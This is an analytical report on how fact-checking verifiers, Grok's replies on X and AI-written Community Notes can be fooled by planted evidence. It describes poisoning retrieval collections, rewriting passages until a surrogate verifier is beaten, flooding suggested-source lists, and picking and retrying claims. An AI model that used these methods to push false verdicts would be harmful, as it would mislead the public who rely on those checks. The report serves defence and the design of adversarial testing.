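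ReliabilityRAG, a defence for web search by Shen, Imana and colleagues, combines source ratings with the idea behind RobustRAG. It looks for a large set of documents that do not contradict one another, favouring the more reliable ones. Chen and colleagues list it among the later designs with proven guarantees. Like the voting guarantee, its protection holds only if the attacker controls a limited number of documents, and it cannot find a contradiction if the false page is the only one on the subject.

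A verifier could also check the claims made in the evidence. When a passage says that the CDC has changed its guidance on pets and COVID-19, the verifier could look for that guidance on the CDC's website. Some of ADMIT's passages would probably fail even a simple check. The one about a Kentucky regulation closing KFC's restaurants also says that all "Illinois-based" stores have shut, and another attributes its findings to a "fictional" Harvard department.

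A verifier that looks for confirmation needs to use a source that the attacker cannot write to, such as the website of the organisation cited. The ReAct agents could run any number of searches, but only in the collection that the attacker had poisoned, where one planted passage could confirm another. Many passages cite no organisation, or cite an unnamed study or a leaked document that nobody can look up. A verifier could give such passages little weight, but it would then also discount some honest journalism that relies on confidential sources. Neither Wu and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested checks against a source outside the attacker's control, so the effect of such checks on their attacks is unknown.

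### Attackers who know the defence

No test of ADMIT, Fact2Fiction, RAGuard or TRACE involved an attacker who adapted to the defence. Wu and colleagues anticipated simple filters by requiring readable passages and avoiding copies of the claim, but did not revise their passages after seeing how a defence worked. Fact2Fiction resisted the filter for similar texts only because its texts already answered different questions.

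Attackers could often adapt to these defences easily. An attacker using ADMIT could add group voting or consolidation to the surrogate verifier, then rewrite passages as usual until they defeat it. Against group voting, the attacker could write passages different enough to fall into two of the three groups. The success rates measured with these defences are therefore probably lower than an informed attacker would achieve. Keeping the defence secret might delay such an attacker, but like withholding justifications, it would also prevent outsiders from checking how the system reaches its verdicts.

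The voting guarantee assumes the worst passages an attacker could write, so knowing about it does not help an attacker write better ones. However, an attacker can use it to work out how many passages to plant: at least five for a claim with ten agreeing sources, and one or two for a claim with one source.

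## From benchmark claims to claims chosen by an attacker

A successful attack does more harm when the verdict reaches readers before anyone has checked it. In late 2026, a chatbot on X can deliver unchecked verdicts many thousands of times a day to users who ask whether a post is true. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how often such a system would fail under attack, because an attacker would not choose the claims in a benchmark.

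### Who relies on automated verdicts

| Use | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for fact-checkers | Finds claims and evidence, and may suggest a verdict | What to publish |
| Grok's replies on X | Judges the post and publishes an answer | Nothing before the answer appears |
| AI-written Community Notes | Chooses posts, researches them and drafts notes | Whether a note appears under the post |
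| Checks on what an AI agent reads | Accepts or rejects a text before the agent uses or stores it | Usually nothing about the individual text |

Users on X often reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's chatbot, typically answers within seconds. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a 10% sample of the replies that used one of four such phrases in January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 queries, which implies a total of nearly half a million. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers often have little to check them against.

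People also use Grok's answers to persuade others. In *Hey chatbot, is this true?*, Chopra, Dubey and Pestre (2025) reported for AFP that Grok had called an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda genuine, and that many users then cited its answer as evidence. X has replaced that version of Grok, but a favourable verdict is still useful to anyone spreading a false story.

Community Notes are corrections that appear under posts on X once enough volunteer raters who normally disagree have found them helpful. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that raters approved in June 2026, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, gives 55% for September. Raters do filter the system's output, approving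 only about 9% of its notes. But on 42% of the posts with an approved note, no human contributor had proposed one.

Some other projects involve people earlier. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, describes building an AI notewriter for the US midterms in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. She approves each note before raters see it. X has also tested notes that AI drafts on request and contributors then improve, according to Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*.

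In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) notes that journalists often give cost as a reason for not adopting verifiers. He proposes that AI agents also use verifiers to check the documents they find before acting on them. This would be especially useful for an agent with long-term memory, because a false statement it stores could affect its decisions months later.

### Choosing the claim and trying again

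A benchmark score is a verifier's average accuracy on claims that were not chosen to defeat it. A verifier that scores 90% may make its errors at random or mostly on one kind of claim, such as comparisons of dates. If the errors are concentrated, an attacker who finds the weak kind can submit only claims of that kind and succeed far more than 10% of the time.

The attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

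$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attack independently has a probability $p = 0.1$ of fooling the verifier, an attacker who makes $n = 10$ attempts has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which lowers the figure. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time on half the claims and never on the other half, which still averages 10%. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds on 89% of the first half, or about 45% of all claims. If attacks always succeed on one claim in ten and never on the rest, repeating an attack on the same claim gains nothing, and the overall rate stays at 10%.

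The ADMIT results show how large this effect can be. The attack's first attempt succeeded on 41% of claims. If five attempts per claim had been independent, they would have fooled the surrogate on 93 of 100 claims, but they fooled it on only 65 because some claims were much harder to attack than others.

An attacker can get around this by changing the claim. If one claim in ten always works, trying ten different claims brings the chance of success back to about 65%. This helps someone who wants to damage a politician and does not care which false story does it, but not a company that needs a verifier to endorse one particular statement about its product.

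An attacker who retries also has to find out which attempts worked. This is easy with Grok because it replies in public, and the attacker can share the one mistaken answer without mentioning the correct ones.

Good results on ordinary posts are therefore only partly reassuring. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%. Since the professionals themselves often differed, Grok did about as well as could be expected. But an attacker would select posts that Grok gets wrong, which the researchers did not do.

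### What a small fall in accuracy can hide

Suppose a platform checks 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. Its verifier accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. An attacker might raise the acceptance rate to 58% for all 100 false claims, or for only ten of them. These rates are illustrative.

| | No attack | All 100 false claims attacked | Ten false claims attacked |
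|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| False claims accepted | 10 | 58 | about 15 |
| False share of accepted claims | 1.2% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 85.2% | 89.5% |

The large attack makes accepted claims more than five times as likely to be false, yet overall accuracy falls by less than five points because most claims are true. The small attack barely changes any totals. A platform that monitored only average accuracy would probably miss it, even though the ten targeted claims might be the ones that mattered most to the attacker.

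The mix of claims matters as much as the error rates. If half of the 1,000 claims were false, the share of accepted claims that are false would rise from 10% to 39% under the large attack. This mix may be closer to what Grok sees. Wack and Warren found that, of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. These are Grok's own verdicts, so they give only a rough idea of how many of the posts were true.

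Verifiers can also reject true claims. In the original example, the verifier wrongly rejects 90 true claims and correctly rejects 90 false ones, so half of the claims it labels false are true even before an attack. Someone who wants people to doubt an accurate report may only need to draw attention to one of these errors.

If Grok wrongly rejects a true post, contributors can't use Community Notes to correct the error, because X does not display notes that confirm a post. In Wack and Warren's data, contributors still wrote 2,981 notes verifying posts, none of which could appear.

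### False claims that no document contradicts

Most of the experiments on planted evidence included some true text that contradicted the false claim. Outside benchmarks, such text may not exist. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a false claim that COVID-19 vaccine production could kill half a million sharks. News outlets would probably report this if it were true, but nobody had any reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks until fact-checkers took up the claim. The fact-checkers refuted it by showing that it wrongly assumed the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

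To find out how common this is, Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 that involved images, scam pages or other material that a text-based verifier could not handle. The table shows the main method fact-checkers used for the other 75.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence that directly contradicted it | 20 |
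| Evidence about the source or reasoning behind it | 35 |
| Showing that it came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

Fact-checkers refuted only about 27% of the claims with the kind of evidence that a standard verifier looks for. For another 49 claims, they needed what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence was the claimant's source or referred to it. One post, for instance, described protests in Holland as opposition to COVID-19 measures, when the protesters were objecting to gas extraction. A news report about gas protests does not contradict the post by itself, since both protests could have taken place. It refutes the post only if someone establishes that the two describe the same event.

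A verifier that works only from the claim's wording can't easily do this. Recent verifiers can do some of it, because they may check where a story first appeared, as with Sean Connery's letter to Apple. The 27% figure comes from 75 claims checked by two American organisations, and it counts only the main method used for each, though fact-checkers sometimes combined several. It is therefore not a limit on what software could refute.

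Even so, the study helps to explain why benchmark accuracy can overstate how well models handle new claims. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets and found that every dataset containing real misinformation either lacked enough evidence to refute it or included evidence leaked from fact-checkers' articles. They also showed that models trained on MultiFC, one of the largest datasets, relied on the leaked evidence. Such a model does well when someone has already debunked the claim, but an attacker can invent a claim that nobody has debunked yet. In the earlier experiments, planted text worked best when nothing contradicted it.

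Sometimes the contradicting evidence exists but the software cannot read it. DiResta found that US state and local government websites frequently block automated retrieval, as do social media platforms, where election officials may post their explanations. Her bot then cannot use the information until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. People who publish false pages for bots to find have no reason to block retrieval.

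### False text as a security problem

Security researchers have paid much attention to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a document and an AI agent obeys them. Many defences therefore look for commands in text that should contain only information. Schlichtkrull argues that an attacker does not need commands, because false information can lead an agent to the same action. In his example, an agent is shopping for airline tickets. An attacker could write a web page that instructs the agent to ignore cheaper competitors, but a filter could recognise the instruction. The attacker could instead promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. This promise contains no instruction, and an honest seller could make it too, but if it is false, the agent will waste its user's money.

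Some people already write false text to deceive machines. Schlichtkrull cites reports of fake eBay listings for a scarce graphics card that were meant to trick automated buyers and included warnings to keep human buyers away.

He created 60 scenarios in which an agent's search returned a misleading document, such as an appeal from a fake charity. He then asked 19 language models whether to include the document's information in a summary for the user. Inclusion rates ranged from 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.3% for several other models. The models included the fake charity appeals almost every time. Larger models did not consistently have lower inclusion rates, and all of the models tested now have successors.

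Schlichtkrull repeated the test after giving the models a sentence that refuted the document, a warning about its source, or both. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 90% to 45% with the refutation, 25% with the warning and 6.7% with both. Source warnings worked at least as well as refutations for every model, which supports telling verifiers where their evidence comes from.

These improvements are probably larger than a real verifier would achieve. Schlichtkrull supplied accurate refutations and warnings, while an agent would have to produce them itself. He points out that the leading systems of the time correctly verified only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. The rates also cover only misleading documents. A model that rejected every document that came with a warning would score perfectly but would be of little use if the warnings were sometimes wrong.

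An agent searches to learn something new, so it can't protect itself by rejecting everything it reads. If it relies on a verifier to decide what to believe, an attacker who can mislead the verifier can also mislead the agent.

### How realistic are the attacks?

Laboratory success rates may not apply to the live web. Attackers in the experiments usually have write access to the evidence and know the exact claim, and sometimes their texts compete with only a few hundred others. Real search engines rank pages partly by reputation, and people may review a verdict before it spreads.

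Source ranking is the most convincing of these objections. In the tests by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots usually debunked state propaganda and sometimes judged its sources. ChatGPT, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. ADMIT's verifiers saw only text, so they could not have made that judgment. Laboratory rates therefore probably overstate the danger for well-reported events. They may be more accurate for obscure fabrications such as the hot-dog contest, where the attacker needed only a website that a search engine would index.

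On X, users can also supply material to the Community Writer without going through a search engine. One of its two writing models receives a list of the sources that users suggested most often when requesting a note, all links to posts on X. A coordinated group could try to fill this list with misleading posts. The model may reject them, and raters would still have to approve the resulting note. Miller and colleagues evaluated the system in ordinary use, so they did not test how well it would resist such a group.

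The assumption that the attacker knows the exact claim is realistic on X when the attacker wrote the post. Users normally ask Grok about a post by replying to it, so Grok receives the attacker's own wording. The assumption is less realistic for rumours that people retell in their own words.

The size of the evidence collection may matter less than it seems to, since ADMIT's passages also reached the top results among millions of others. But the retriever in that experiment ranked passages only by how well they matched the query, so the results can't show how many would still have reached the top if the ranking had also considered reputation.

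Human review protects better against false notes than against missing ones. To get a false note displayed, an attacker would have to persuade raters with different political views, but an attacker who only wants a false post to stay uncorrected can often rely on the raters to do nothing. DiResta reports that 88% of notes never get enough ratings for a decision. When a false story spread that the politician James Talarico had been admitted to a mental institution, contributors proposed more than a hundred notes on the most popular posts about it, but only about 2% had been approved when she checked.

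Grok's answers do not go through this process. In Wack and Warren's final sample, only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about carried a displayed note, so for most of these posts Grok was the only one of the two systems to give readers a verdict.

### What a test before deployment should report

Liu and colleagues note that researchers have no common framework for testing attacks on claims, meaning no standard models, measures or limits on how much an attacker may change. A company could therefore choose a weak attack and truthfully report that its verifier resisted it. A test report is informative only if it describes the attacker as carefully as the verifier.

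The description should include how many texts the attacker could plant, how many queries they could make, and whether they saw justifications or only verdicts. Because attackers retry, the testers should report the success rate after one, five and ten attempts, both for repeated attacks on one claim and for attacks on a group of claims that would serve the attacker equally well. As the earlier arithmetic shows, a verifier can be strong in one case and weak in the other.

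Testers should run each attack twice, once with true evidence in the collection and once without it. In the second run, the right verdict for an unsupported claim is usually "not enough information", and testers can measure how often the planted text leads the system to a different verdict. A single average would depend on how many well-documented claims the testers included, which may not reflect the claims that users will ask about.

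Testers should also count errors separately by direction, because accepting a false claim, rejecting a true one, and changing a verdict to "not enough information" help different attackers. They should report accuracy without an attack alongside these figures, since a verifier that always answers "not enough information" has no true or false verdicts to reverse. If people review the verdicts, testers should measure how many of the errors those reviewers catch.

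Testers who play the attacker should know the defence and have time to adapt to it. Real attackers could do both against the Community Writer, because X has published its code and prompts. They could rehearse against a close copy that replaces X's specially trained version of Grok with another language model. A test in which the attackers had never seen the prompts would therefore be too easy to pass.

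The number of claims tested limits what a good result can prove. If no attack succeeds in 300 independent trials, the true success rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no successes only about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success. Even then, the result holds only for the kinds of claims and attacks in the test.

It also holds only for the version the testers used. Miller and colleagues paused updates to the Community Writer's code, models and feeds of posts for four weeks in June to measure a stable system. Once updates resume, a company would have to repeat the attacks to know whether its earlier results still apply.
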